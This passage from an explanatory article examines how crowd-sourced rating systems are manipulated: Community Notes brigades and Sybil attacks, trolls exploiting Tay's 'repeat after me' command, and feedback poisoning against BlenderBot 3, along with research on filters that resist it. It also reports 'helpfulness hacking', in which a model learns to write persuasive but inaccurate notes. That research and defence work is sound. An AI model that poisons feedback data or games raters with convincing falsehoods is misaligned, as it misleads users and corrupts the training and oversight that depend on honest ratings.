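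### Ninety votes to ten

Once the software has the raters' positions, scoring a note is like fitting a straight line to points on a graph. Each point's horizontal position is the rater's position, and its height is the rating. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the slope of the line is f_n, and that its height at position zero gives i_n.

Suppose 90 raters at −0.5 call a note helpful and ten raters at +0.5 call it unhelpful. If we ignore the penalties and any differences in leniency, the line falls from 1 at −0.5 to 0 at +0.5, so its height at position zero is 0.5. Subtracting μ leaves a score of 0.33, and the note fails, although its 90% support would have passed the old 84% rule. Another 900 supporters at −0.5 wouldn't help, because the line is already at 1 there. If all 100 raters approve, the line is flat at 1 and the score is 0.83.

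The note can appear even if only some of the ten opponents change their minds. If two do, the score rises to 0.43, but the slope is −0.8, which is still too one-sided. If six do, the score is 0.63 and the slope is −0.4, so the note appears.

In this example, one opponent's rating affects the score nine times as much as one supporter's, because there are nine times as many supporters. This makes it hard for the larger side to get a note approved just by having more raters, but it also gives a few people on the smaller side a lot of power to block one.

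Wojcik and colleagues tested the method by showing notes to representative samples of Twitter users. The notes it selected seemed helpful to people with a wider range of political views than the notes selected by the 84% rule did, and they improved understanding of the claims in the tweets. On Twitter itself, people who saw the notes were significantly less likely to share the tweets.

### Voting good notes down

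Brigades try to remove notes. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy seeking methamphetamine earned "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost that status. The timing of the loss is suspicious, although notes also lose their status when ordinary raters dislike them. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other.

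Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested how many bad raters the system can withstand. They ran X's published code on simulated ratings because nobody knows for certain which real notes deserve to appear. Each main test had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. The bad raters voted honestly on poor notes but marked down good ones.

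When about 12% of raters did this consistently, only unhelpful notes appeared. The bad raters didn't need to coordinate to cause this.

X's software has a filter that should have caught the bad raters. It ignores people whose ratings match the system's decisions on notes less than two-thirds of the time, and it worked well when bad raters were fairly rare. But the system bases those decisions on the ratings. When bad raters made up around 12% of all raters, they had shifted the consensus so far that their ratings no longer looked unusual, and the filter stopped removing them. Slashdot's metamoderation had a similar weakness because it also judged raters by what other users thought.

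In another test, the bad raters targeted only helpful notes with one political slant. Suppressing all of these took about 20% of raters and hardly affected the other side's notes. A real group that kept this up would have captured half of the system. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, 5% to 19% of raters were enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. This attack would be easier to notice, though, because the share of targeted-slant notes that appeared fell from around 20% to around 1%.

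These percentages are hard to apply to X. Its data for June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 people. The simulated bad raters also knew which notes were good, which real ones wouldn't. But the simulation spread them randomly across all notes, while a real coordinated group can target one note and may need only a few votes.

### Faking agreement between opponents

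Requiring agreement across opposing groups makes it harder to push a bad note through, because like-minded accounts all fall on the same side of the scale. But the software infers people's viewpoints only from their past ratings. Selvam and colleagues asked whether someone could exploit this with a Sybil attack, using accounts whose rating histories make them look like opponents. If those accounts later agreed about a note, the software would treat the note as bridging opposing viewpoints. The researchers tested this in simulation, using data X published in January 2025, and didn't manipulate any notes on the live site.

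They found that fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median of 0.24 over the 0.40 threshold, assuming the fake accounts could take any position on the scale. For the narrower range that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure was 7.0%. Notes closer to the threshold were easier to push over it. None of the notes below −0.05, the level at which X marks a note as unhelpful, could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings.

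The attack would cost about $30 a note, not accounting for other safeguards. Nearly all of that is for phone numbers, because X requires each rater to verify one and the cheapest plans cost about $3 a month. Labor for the ten ratings adds about 50 cents.

Selvam and colleagues also found that the formula can raise a note's score in response to a "not helpful" rating. If everyone who likes a note is close to −0.5 and then somebody at −1 rates it "not helpful", the best-fitting line now rises from left to right, so it is higher at position zero than before. The line predicts that the note would be even more popular on the other side, although nobody there has rated it.

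The $30 estimate covers only the basic formula, and X has several other defences. A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero before it can appear. The software also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, so an attacker who reuses the same ten accounts to save money is easier to detect. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A bad note that does appear may not last long, because many more people then rate it.

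### Choosing who rates

X responded to the findings by adding a check that makes it harder for attackers to choose their targets. Contributors often rate notes they come across or somebody has told them to look for. X also asks them to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". The software now recalculates each note's score using only the ratings X asked for. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't show the note.

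If X asked a random 1% of eligible raters about each note, someone with ten fake accounts would usually have none in the sample. To get ten fake accounts into the sample, they would need about 1,000 on average, and the phone plans would cost $3,000 a month instead of $30. Slashdot similarly used random selection to stop metamoderators from seeking out their friends' votes.

The hundredfold increase comes from a cost model, and 1% is only an illustration. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes for X, so the people who measured the weakness also helped design the remedy. As they describe it, the check can only block a note, so it wouldn't help a good note that a brigade had voted down, as seems to have happened in the Jacqueline Kennedy case.

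Another way to limit the influence of bad raters is to give their ratings less weight. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that X's formula treats everyone as equally informative after accounting for viewpoint. They replace i_n with ρ_u × i_n, where ρ_u measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of notes after removing the effects of leniency and viewpoint. Someone who rates at random should get a ρ_u near zero and have very little influence.

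Goyal and colleagues tried this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, their version matched the existing method's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings, and simulated brigades moved the scores much less. But it still estimates quality from the ratings, so a large enough group might shift the estimates and earn a high weight. Similarly, the bad raters in Truong and colleagues' simulation got past the filter.

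### Notes that never get a decision

X's caution leaves most notes undecided. By January 2025 users had written 1.85 million notes, according to Selvam and colleagues. X was showing 7.9% of them as helpful and had marked 4.0% as unhelpful, while the other 88.1% still needed more ratings. The notes that did appear took an average of 26 hours, by which time most people had probably stopped looking at the post.

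Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, attributes much of the backlog to the penalty on large scores. It has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note:

score = r × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of real ratings, and r is their average after subtracting μ, leniency and the effect of viewpoint. The unanimous note in the earlier example, with an r of 0.83, would reach 0.40 with nine ratings. A note with an r of 0.50 would need 36.

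This makes it harder for a few lucky or fake ratings to get a note approved. But Laprevotte found about 530,000 undecided notes that met X's other main requirements and failed only on the score. A third of these had a high enough average but too few ratings. Many will never get more ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received none from qualified raters after their first day.

Laprevotte proposed publishing notes by precedent instead. The software would record four measurements for each side of the scale, eight in total: the strength of the support, the strength of the opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with views far from the centre. A note could appear if it did at least as well on all eight as five notes that X had already shown, on any topic. It would also need a minimum amount of support, and it would fail if any note that X had marked unhelpful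 did at least as well on all eight. It would have to pass these tests again with one imaginary hostile rating added.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule published 35,945 notes that X hadn't. When both systems accepted a note, the rule published it sooner, by a median of 0.9 hours. Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from people X had shown notes at random. About 86% of these ratings were favourable for the added notes, compared with 91% for all the notes X had published.

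The rule would make some attacks harder and others easier. If X used it alongside the current system, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%. But because notes, good or bad, would need less evidence to be published, five such accounts could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

### Training a model to write for both sides

Developers can also use the score that bridging gives each note to train a language model. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. In their plan, both people and models write notes, but only people rate them. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a new draft. The Community Notes formula then uses those predictions to calculate a predicted i_n,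 which is the reward for the model that wrote the draft.

This differs from ordinary preference training, in which an answer that 90% of raters prefer earns a high score even if the other 10% all belong to the same group. With a bridging reward, a model can't earn a high score by pleasing only the larger group.

A model might earn good ratings by being persuasive, though. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but aren't accurate. A model could also settle on a bland style that nobody objects to, so they suggest rewarding novelty as well. They also worry that models could produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate.

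The term "reinforcement learning from community feedback" now also covers rewards unrelated to bridging. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it for feedback that comes from citations of scientific papers. Citations show how much attention a paper received, not whether groups that usually disagree both thought it was good.

X has put much of Li and colleagues' plan into practice. It has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025. The largest of these programs is the Community Writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues at X describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). One of its two writing models is a version of the chatbot Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. The training uses "inputs about what people previously found helpful", a less precise description than Li and colleagues give of their bridging reward.

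In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings. To save volunteers' time, it predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note and discards weak drafts. It also checks the ratings on its notes every minute and may delete a note after as few as three ratings, depending partly on how people in different parts of the viewpoint scale voted.

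X limits how many notes an AI program can submit each day based on its success rate, which is the share of its earlier notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A program with a rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% can submit 500. AI programs have helped raise the number of notes X shows each day by 86% in about a year.

These results show that the Community Writer is good at satisfying raters, as its designers intended, but not whether it has learned to do so with inaccurate notes. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Allen and others that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate, but that study came out before X allowed AI writers.

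False ratings that got past X's filters could also end up in the model's training data. But for now, people rate each new note before the public sees it, so they have a chance to catch errors the model has learned.

### Overlap and a single main dispute

Bridging works only if enough people have rated the same notes, because otherwise the software can't identify who usually disagrees with whom. During Birdwatch's first 45 weeks, 7,544 people rated 15,368 notes but supplied only about 0.14% of the possible ratings. Goyal and colleagues report that a typical rater still rates fewer than 1% of all notes. The software places people with few ratings near zero, so it treats newcomers as politically neutral, and approval from neutral raters especially helps a note.

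In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the system wrongly held back only 1.3% of helpful notes when 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes. When ratings were about as sparse as on X, it held back roughly 40% or more in most tests, even though all the raters were still honest. The researchers also changed the mix of notes between these tests, so missing ratings may not explain the whole difference.

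The system also needs one main axis of disagreement, because it describes each person's viewpoint with a single number. This simplification is reasonable for American politics, where one dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in votes in Congress, as Goyal and colleagues note. With more dimensions, the system would have to estimate more numbers per person from the same few ratings. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra dimensions might also lead it to treat people with different tastes in humour or writing style as opponents, and count their agreement as bridging.

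Software that uses only one dimension, however, can miss a dispute that doesn't follow the usual political lines. If a false health rumour is equally popular on the left and the right, a note that repeats it could get a high score, because the software doesn't count the people who know better as a separate side.

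## Tay and BlenderBot 3: chatbots taught by the public

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Unlike the AI writers on Community Notes, Tay answered strangers in public without waiting for anyone's approval. Within a day it had praised Hitler and Microsoft had taken it offline. Meta was more cautious with BlenderBot 3 in 2022, collecting months of public ratings before training a new model on them.

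Tay and BlenderBot 3 are older systems, much weaker than current chatbots. BlenderBot 3 is still useful to study because Meta published the public's ratings and paid other people to check them.

### What Tay repeated and what it learned

Microsoft designed Tay to write like a 19-year-old American and to entertain people aged 18 to 24. At launch, the company said it had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it (Fortune, 2016). Tay would also record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. It soon had more than 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016).

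There is good evidence that trolls exploited Tay's "repeat after me" function, but very little that Tay then "internalized" some of their language and used it unprompted. An article in the AI Incident Database makes both claims, and it is typical of the usual story that trolls taught Tay to be racist.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and from /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. Those users started a thread about Tay at 11 a.m. and trolled the bot more or less at random for almost six hours, which got some laughs but didn't obviously change Tay. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. Anyone could then make Tay tweet words they had written and share a screenshot.

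People can manipulate a bot even if it doesn't learn from them. Another Fortune article (2016) reported that Coca-Cola had launched a bot the year before to retweet messages from fans, and that Gawker Media had got it to retweet excerpts from *Mein Kampf*.

The blogger at first believed that Tay was also storing the repeated text and reusing it in other conversations. He withdrew the claim a few hours later because he had searched for examples and found none.

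Tay posted some offensive tweets without being asked to repeat anything. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) describes an ordinary conversation in which someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay also made a crude remark about rape to an MIT Technology Review reporter who had gently teased it about pop music.

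Replies like these could have come from Tay's original training data, though people often treat them as proof that Tay had learned from trolls. Microsoft had trained Tay on public text before the launch, and a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text could easily put Hitler and atheism together without a troll's help. Within 15 hours Tay had also contradicted itself by calling feminism a "cancer" and saying that it loved feminism. It could have learned both views from trolls and their opponents, but it could equally have picked up conflicting opinions from the original data.

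Microsoft never disclosed whether the public's conversations had changed Tay's model, or how quickly they could have. In its first statement, quoted by DW, the company blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), published two days after the launch, it wrote that it was "deeply sorry" and admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but didn't name the feature that the attackers had used.

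It also did not explain why the repeat function existed. The blogger guessed that developers had used it for testing and forgotten to remove it, and later found a similar command in ALICE, an older chatbot. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on Tay insisted that it was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. Neither could point to Tay's code. Microsoft had prepared for some trolling by giving Tay a fixed response to Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, but such rules only help with topics someone has anticipated.

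A chatbot can pick up abuse from its users. The same blog quotes a developer whose own bot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He searched the logs and traced the change to one vitriolic person. He left the bot running to see whether other people's conversations would dilute the racism. Several months later they mostly had, though the bot still occasionally said something racist. This is only an anecdote, but it's a clearer case of feedback poisoning than Tay. It also resembles an example of a poisoning attack from NIST, the US standards agency, in which somebody slips inappropriate language into the conversation records that a chatbot learns from.

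According to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, Microsoft deleted many of Tay's offensive tweets and blocked users who had prompted them. If Tay was only repeating what users said, removing the repeat function would have fixed the problem, but if it had learned from the trolls, Microsoft would also have needed to restore or retrain the model.

### BlenderBot 3's slower loop

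Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 on a public web page for adults in the United States. It had 175 billion weights, could search the internet, and stored notes on what a user had told it. The title of *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that "continually" learns, but according to a footnote, Meta would train it in large batches and "the model is not updated online". A troll could therefore spoil his own conversation but couldn't immediately change what the model told other users.

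Users of BlenderBot 3 could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they were asked to mark the reply as off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or bad in some other way. The bot then apologised, and sometimes asked what it should have written. A separate safety program checked both the user's and the bot's messages, and made the bot change the subject if it found something unsafe.

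*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 227,637 conversations, with about 5.2 million messages, from the launch until 17 November 2022. About 31% of users left at least one rating, a high share for an open system, but they rated only about 4.5% of the bot's replies. The ratings were split almost evenly between thumbs up and thumbs down.

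About 30% of participants had what the researchers called adversarial conversations, in which people tested the bot's limits or sent it abuse. These made up 26% of the conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety program flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. One flagged message was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, and two were enough in one of average length.

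Publicity seems to have attracted a lot of the trouble. Before the launch, Meta tested the bot on a small group recruited through adverts and saw much less abuse and much less talk about politics or Meta. After the news coverage, many visitors wanted to discuss Facebook and its chief executive. Ju and colleagues also expect trolls to differ between deployments, and mention the contrast between Tay and Xiaoice, an earlier Microsoft chatbot in China that had already talked to millions of people.

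### Checking the public's ratings

To find out how good the ratings were, Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to judge a sample of messages. Three judged each message, and the majority decided. The table shows how many of the bot's replies they considered good, grouped by what the user had done.

| User's reaction | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
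| Thumbs up | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down: other | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

The researchers learned fairly little from a thumbs up, since crowdworkers also approved of most replies that nobody had rated. A thumbs down was much more informative, but crowdworkers often disagreed with it. If the sample was representative, they would have approved of almost half of all the replies that users disliked.

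Trolls can't explain most of the 45.8% of "inappropriate" replies that crowdworkers thought were good, because the figure was almost as high in standard conversations as in adversarial ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was sincere, so throwing it all out would waste useful data.

The rarity of inappropriate replies explains more of the mistaken flags. Crowdworkers found only 1.1% of the bot's replies inappropriate, which would be about 30,000 in the whole collection. Users flagged just 2,272 replies, and crowdworkers considered roughly 1,000 of those good. But the bot had sent more than two million good replies, so users mistakenly flagged only about one in 2,200 of them. A few slips or unusually strict users would be enough to produce that many mistakes. The other flags could have caught at most about 4% of the inappropriate replies, so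 users missed far more inappropriate replies than they flagged good ones by mistake.

The crowdworkers could also be wrong, because they were judging other people's conversations, and a reply that looks harmless to a stranger may not look harmless to the person who received it. Still, they gave Meta a second opinion from people who had no part in the original vote, which Digg and Reddit lacked.

### What made BlenderBot 3x better

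Meta used this data to train an improved model, BlenderBot 3x. The researchers first built a reward model and tested it on messages that three crowdworkers had unanimously judged good or bad.

A reward model trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public was right 80.7% of the time. The researchers then filtered out suspicious users, whose ratings disagreed too often with the model's predictions, and accuracy rose to 82.0%. Replacing the public's ratings with 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers, about a quarter as many, raised accuracy much more, to 88.8%. The test somewhat favoured the crowdworkers, because crowdworkers had also supplied its correct answers.

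Adding the filtered public ratings to the crowdworkers' labels raised the accuracy slightly, to 89.2%. But it lowered the reward model's accuracy at telling safe messages from unsafe ones, from 90.4% to 87.6%. The researchers restored that accuracy by adding existing collections of safety examples.

The researchers used the reward model to label the bot's replies from the logs, most of which no user had rated. Training then made replies labelled good more likely and those labelled bad less likely. They also discarded examples labelled good if they came from users who had written unsafe messages. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the model's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

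This is a large improvement, but user filtering explains only a little of it. The training also used the crowdworkers' labels, a better safety program, and hand-written rules against problems such as repeated phrases. The test covered 213 conversations on safe subjects, so it didn't measure how the model handled trolls. The public also liked the new model more. Over 957 conversations, users gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its replies and 2.12% of the old model's.

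Trials with a smaller model help explain the gain. When the researchers trained it to imitate everything users had typed, which is roughly what people assume Tay did, the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training directly on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead raised the share to 85.1%. Using those ratings to train a reward model, which then labeled every reply, raised it to 89.5%. Using the full reward model, with the crowdworkers' labels and safety data, raised it to 90.4% after one round, though that same model was also used to score the replies.

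Better-liked replies weren't necessarily safer. In the most hostile conversations, 64.2% of the small model's replies were safe before it learned from the full reward model, and 59.8% were safe afterwards. The researchers raised the safe share above 99% by adding examples in which the bot declined to discuss a sensitive subject. They also had to include examples of when not to decline, because otherwise the bot kept declining to discuss harmless subjects.

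### Filtering by a user's record

The user filter came from SafetyMix, the test in which Ju and colleagues found that a program's error rate rose from 4% to 31% when half the users were trolls. They assigned about ten messages to each simulated user, and ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. They trained the program on only 200 messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. Safe and unsafe messages counted equally in the score, so a program that labelled every message safe would have had an error rate of 50%.

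The filters looked for suspicious labels in this way:

1. Split the labelled messages into several parts.
2. Train a model on all the parts except one, then use it to predict the labels in that part.
3. Repeat until every message has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
4. Compare each prediction with the label the user gave.

The simplest filter removed every message where the user's label disagreed with the prediction, which cut the error rate from 31% to 19%. It treated each message separately, so it couldn't use the fact that a troll usually misbehaves more than once. Another filter removed everything from any user who disagreed with the predictions too often. On its own this did worse, at 23%, partly because even the trolls had labelled some messages correctly. Using both filters together brought the error rate down to 12%. Perfect knowledge of who was lying would have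 brought it only to 8%, because removing the trolls' data left less to learn from.

Ju and colleagues also tried combining the two kinds of evidence in a single score:

score = α × (trust in this example) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other examples)

Trust in an example is the probability the model assigns to the user's label. The setting α determines how much the example itself counts compared with the user's record. If α is 0.5, an example scores 0.6 by itself, and the user's other examples average 0.2, the combined score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The same example from a user who averages 0.9 would get 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter would remove the example from the first user but keep it from the second.

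This version reached an error rate of 15% against ordinary trolls. Its one advantage over the combined filter was that it did no measurable harm when everybody was honest. The combined filter raised the error from 4% to 5% in that case. It also threw away a lot of good data when there were trolls, because only 54% of the examples it removed should have been removed.

Both filters work only if users keep the same account for a while. A Sybil attacker who opened a new account for every rating would leave no other examples to average, and so could avoid building up a bad record. Like metamoderation, both filters score users by how well they agree with everyone else, so they depend on honest users influencing the model's predictions more than trolls do.

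### Trolls who never looked suspicious

The filters failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only subtle abuse and always mark it safe. Their messages may contain no swear words, so a reader has to understand the meaning to recognize the abuse. Without a filter, these trolls produced an error rate of 21%. The combined filter raised it to 28%, and a filter that only removed suspicious users raised it to 38%.

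The reason isn't entirely clear. The user filter found 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and removed no honest ones, yet it had the worst result. Removing all the trolls' examples would have cut the error to 5%, so filtering was a reasonable idea in principle. Ju and colleagues suspect that the lack of any correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse and the imbalance between safe and unsafe labels were part of the problem. One method that softened doubtful labels instead of removing them neither helped nor did harm.

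They consider this kind of troll realistic, with good reason. Users of a deployed chatbot may not label their own messages, and a developer who treats a missing label as approval in effect marks every message safe. A group could get a similar result without writing any abuse, by giving a thumbs up to subtly bad replies.

Ju and colleagues also tried their method on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's real conversations. Taking a user's other messages into account helped them find the bad ones. But they were looking for rude or unhelpful messages, which are easier to identify than dishonest ratings, and they didn't test repeated rounds of feedback and training. If false ratings get past the filter in one round, they help train the next model, and a later filter that relies on that model may be more likely to accept similar ratings.

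### Asking several people about the same message

In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) proposed keeping the trolls' labels and working out what they really meant. A user who reliably gives the wrong answer is as informative as one who reliably gives the right answer, as long as the developer can tell them apart. To do that, the developer needs several users to rate the same message.

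Suppose five people rate an unsafe message. One honest rater calls it unsafe and four trolls call it safe, so a majority vote gets it wrong. But suppose the software has already estimated that the trolls give the wrong label 95% of the time and the honest rater gives the right one 95% of the time. A "safe" from one of these trolls is 19 times as likely if the message is unsafe (0.95 / 0.05 = 19), and the honest rater's "unsafe" is equally strong evidence. Together the five ratings multiply the odds that the message is unsafe by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million. If 30% of all messages are unsafe, the odds are about a million to one that this one is.

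Learning each rater's habits is hard without knowing any correct answers. Ilagan used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups in people's answers. It starts with a rough division of the messages into group A and group B, then estimates how often each user says "safe" in each group. It uses those estimates to improve the division and repeats both steps until the results settle. This works because honest users tend to agree with each other and contradict consistent trolls.

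However, the ratings can't show which group is safe. Swapping the two groups' labels would make honest users look like trolls and trolls look like honest users, but it would fit the ratings equally well. Ilagan therefore assumed that most messages are safe and labeled the larger group as safe. This is reasonable for a decent chatbot's own replies, though it could fail in a small batch that trolls had filled with abuse. The assumption is harder to adapt to choices between two answers. If the software shows the answers in random order, the first one should be better about half the time, so the two groups would be about the same size. The developer would instead need some comparisons where the better answer is already known.

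To test the method, Ilagan simulated 50 users labelling 200 messages, with five randomly chosen users labelling each message. Even when 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, latent class analysis recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. Trolls who mostly labelled at random were a bigger problem, because their labels had no consistent pattern to decode. When they made up 90% of users, the method was sometimes worse than a majority vote.

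Ilagan argues, probably rightly, that a false consensus would also have fooled the SafetyMix filters, but he lacked the computing power to compare them directly. His trolls were also simple, each with a fixed chance of giving a false label whatever the message was about. A brigade that rated honestly on most subjects and lied only about one politician would look like reliable users who made a few mistakes, just as a careful cheat could on Slashdot.

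The gaslight trolls in SafetyMix would have had more difficulty here, because users couldn't choose which messages to rate and the method drops anyone who gives every message the same label. The same-label rule can also exclude honest users. If 10% of messages are unsafe, a perfectly accurate user who rates 20 messages has about a 12% chance of seeing no unsafe ones and being dropped.

BlenderBot 3 didn't collect the overlapping ratings this method needs, because each user rated replies in their own conversation. Asking other users to rate those replies would expose people's chats to strangers. It would also take more work, since each of Ilagan's users labelled 20 messages, five times as many as the SafetyMix approach would have required.

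### After BlenderBot

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month Xu and colleagues' sample ends, and commercial chatbots soon surpassed BlenderBot. Meta published about 5.9 million messages and 154,000 pieces of feedback so others could study the problem, but outside researchers had no such access to commercial systems' data.

Since then, Han and colleagues at Meta have trained on users' heart reactions, while Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, took their main reward from paid annotators.

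## OpenAssistant and Chatbot Arena: preferences collected from volunteers

Meta paid crowdworkers to check the public's ratings of BlenderBot 3, but two later projects relied on volunteers' judgments. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote example conversations for training a chatbot, then reviewed and ranked each other's work much as forum users do. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from existing chatbots, and their votes produce a public ranking of the models.

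### Three reviews for every message

Companies such as OpenAI kept most of their human feedback private, so OpenAssistant set out to build a public collection. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. People wrote about 95% of the messages, including most of those in the chatbot's role.

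The website split the work into small tasks. Volunteers could choose a type of task or take whatever the site gave them. A conversation grew in four steps:

1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt. This was such a popular task that a lottery decided which prompts went forward.
2. Three volunteers reviewed the prompt, and the site dropped it if their labels marked it as spam or unsuitable.
3. Volunteers added replies, playing either the user or the chatbot, and three people reviewed each reply.
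4. Volunteers ranked the competing chatbot replies to the same message until each reply had three rankings.

The project changed its settings over time, and these numbers date from the paper's publication. By then, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were still single prompts waiting in the lottery, and only 10,968 were complete. Volunteers were evidently much more eager to ask questions than to answer and review them.

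Reviewers first said whether a message was spam, which included trolling. They also marked problems such as hate speech, private information or the wrong language, and could rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on a five-point scale. The site automatically removed messages that several people had marked as spam, and human moderators looked at those marked as having other problems.

Reviewers normally judged whatever message the site gave them, which made it harder for a brigade to protect its own work. If two of the three reviewers could decide the outcome, a group that did 10% of the reviewing would have had a majority on about 3% of messages, and a group that did 30% would have had a majority on about 22%.

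OpenAssistant volunteers could label any message they came across, and the site deleted a reply once it had more than four red flags. Five accounts could therefore remove a reply and any conversation beneath it. The project kept deleted messages and only excluded them from the training data, so moderators could have restored any that were removed by mistake.

### Merging the rankings and finding the trolls

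Under the guidelines, volunteers were to rank replies mainly by accuracy and helpfulness, and to ignore length and their own beliefs. The software then merged the rankings with a method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. It counts how many people preferred each reply to each of the others, accepts the strongest preferences first, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

Suppose two volunteers rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three volunteers prefer A to C and B to C, so the software accepts those preferences first. It then accepts A over B, which has two votes to one, so the final order is A, B, C.

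Tideman wanted a voting rule whose result wouldn't change when somebody added near-copies of a candidate. Such a rule helps when one person can submit several similar replies, but it doesn't protect against extra voters, so two sockpuppets could outvote an honest volunteer when there are only three rankings.

Like Slashdot, OpenAssistant kept a record of each volunteer's work. Volunteers earned many of the points for a reply only after other people ranked it highly, and they could lose points for spam. The points counted towards a public leaderboard but, unlike Slashdot's karma, did not give volunteers more power as raters.

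Moderators also had a private leaderboard called the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and downvotes on their contributions. It helped a small team decide whom to investigate. The project banned people who pasted in answers from ChatGPT. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written so, as on Wikipedia, they could remove one person's work cleanly, at least until someone trained a model on the data.

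To check the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues used a program that scores text for toxicity. In a sample of 74,781 messages, the average obscenity score was 1.97% for deleted messages and 0.57% for the rest, so the volunteers were removing some of the nastier material. The deleted messages still had low scores on average, perhaps partly because volunteers also deleted messages for mistakes or bad grammar. The program also couldn't detect the polite but subtly wrong replies that a careful troll would write.

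### Whose preferences these were

Of the 270 people who answered a survey on OpenAssistant's Discord server, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. These figures are rough because only about 2% of the volunteers responded, and people active in the chat were more likely to do so. A few very active users supplied a large share of the data, which gave their preferences extra weight.

English and Spanish dominated the collection. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent members of the Spanish-speaking AI community. Those people were trying to help, but someone with a large following could recruit a brigade in the same way.

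Models trained on the volunteers' conversations generally did better on standard tests than the models they started from. Reinforcement learning from the volunteers' rankings had mixed results. Of two models with about 30 billion weights, the one trained with reinforcement learning scored higher in a chat comparison judged by other models (1,068 against 979) but lower on a programming test (15% against 20%). The reward model was trained on rankings of answers written by people but had to score answers written by a chatbot, and Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was part of the problem. They recommended the models only for academic research.

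### Votes between anonymous chatbots

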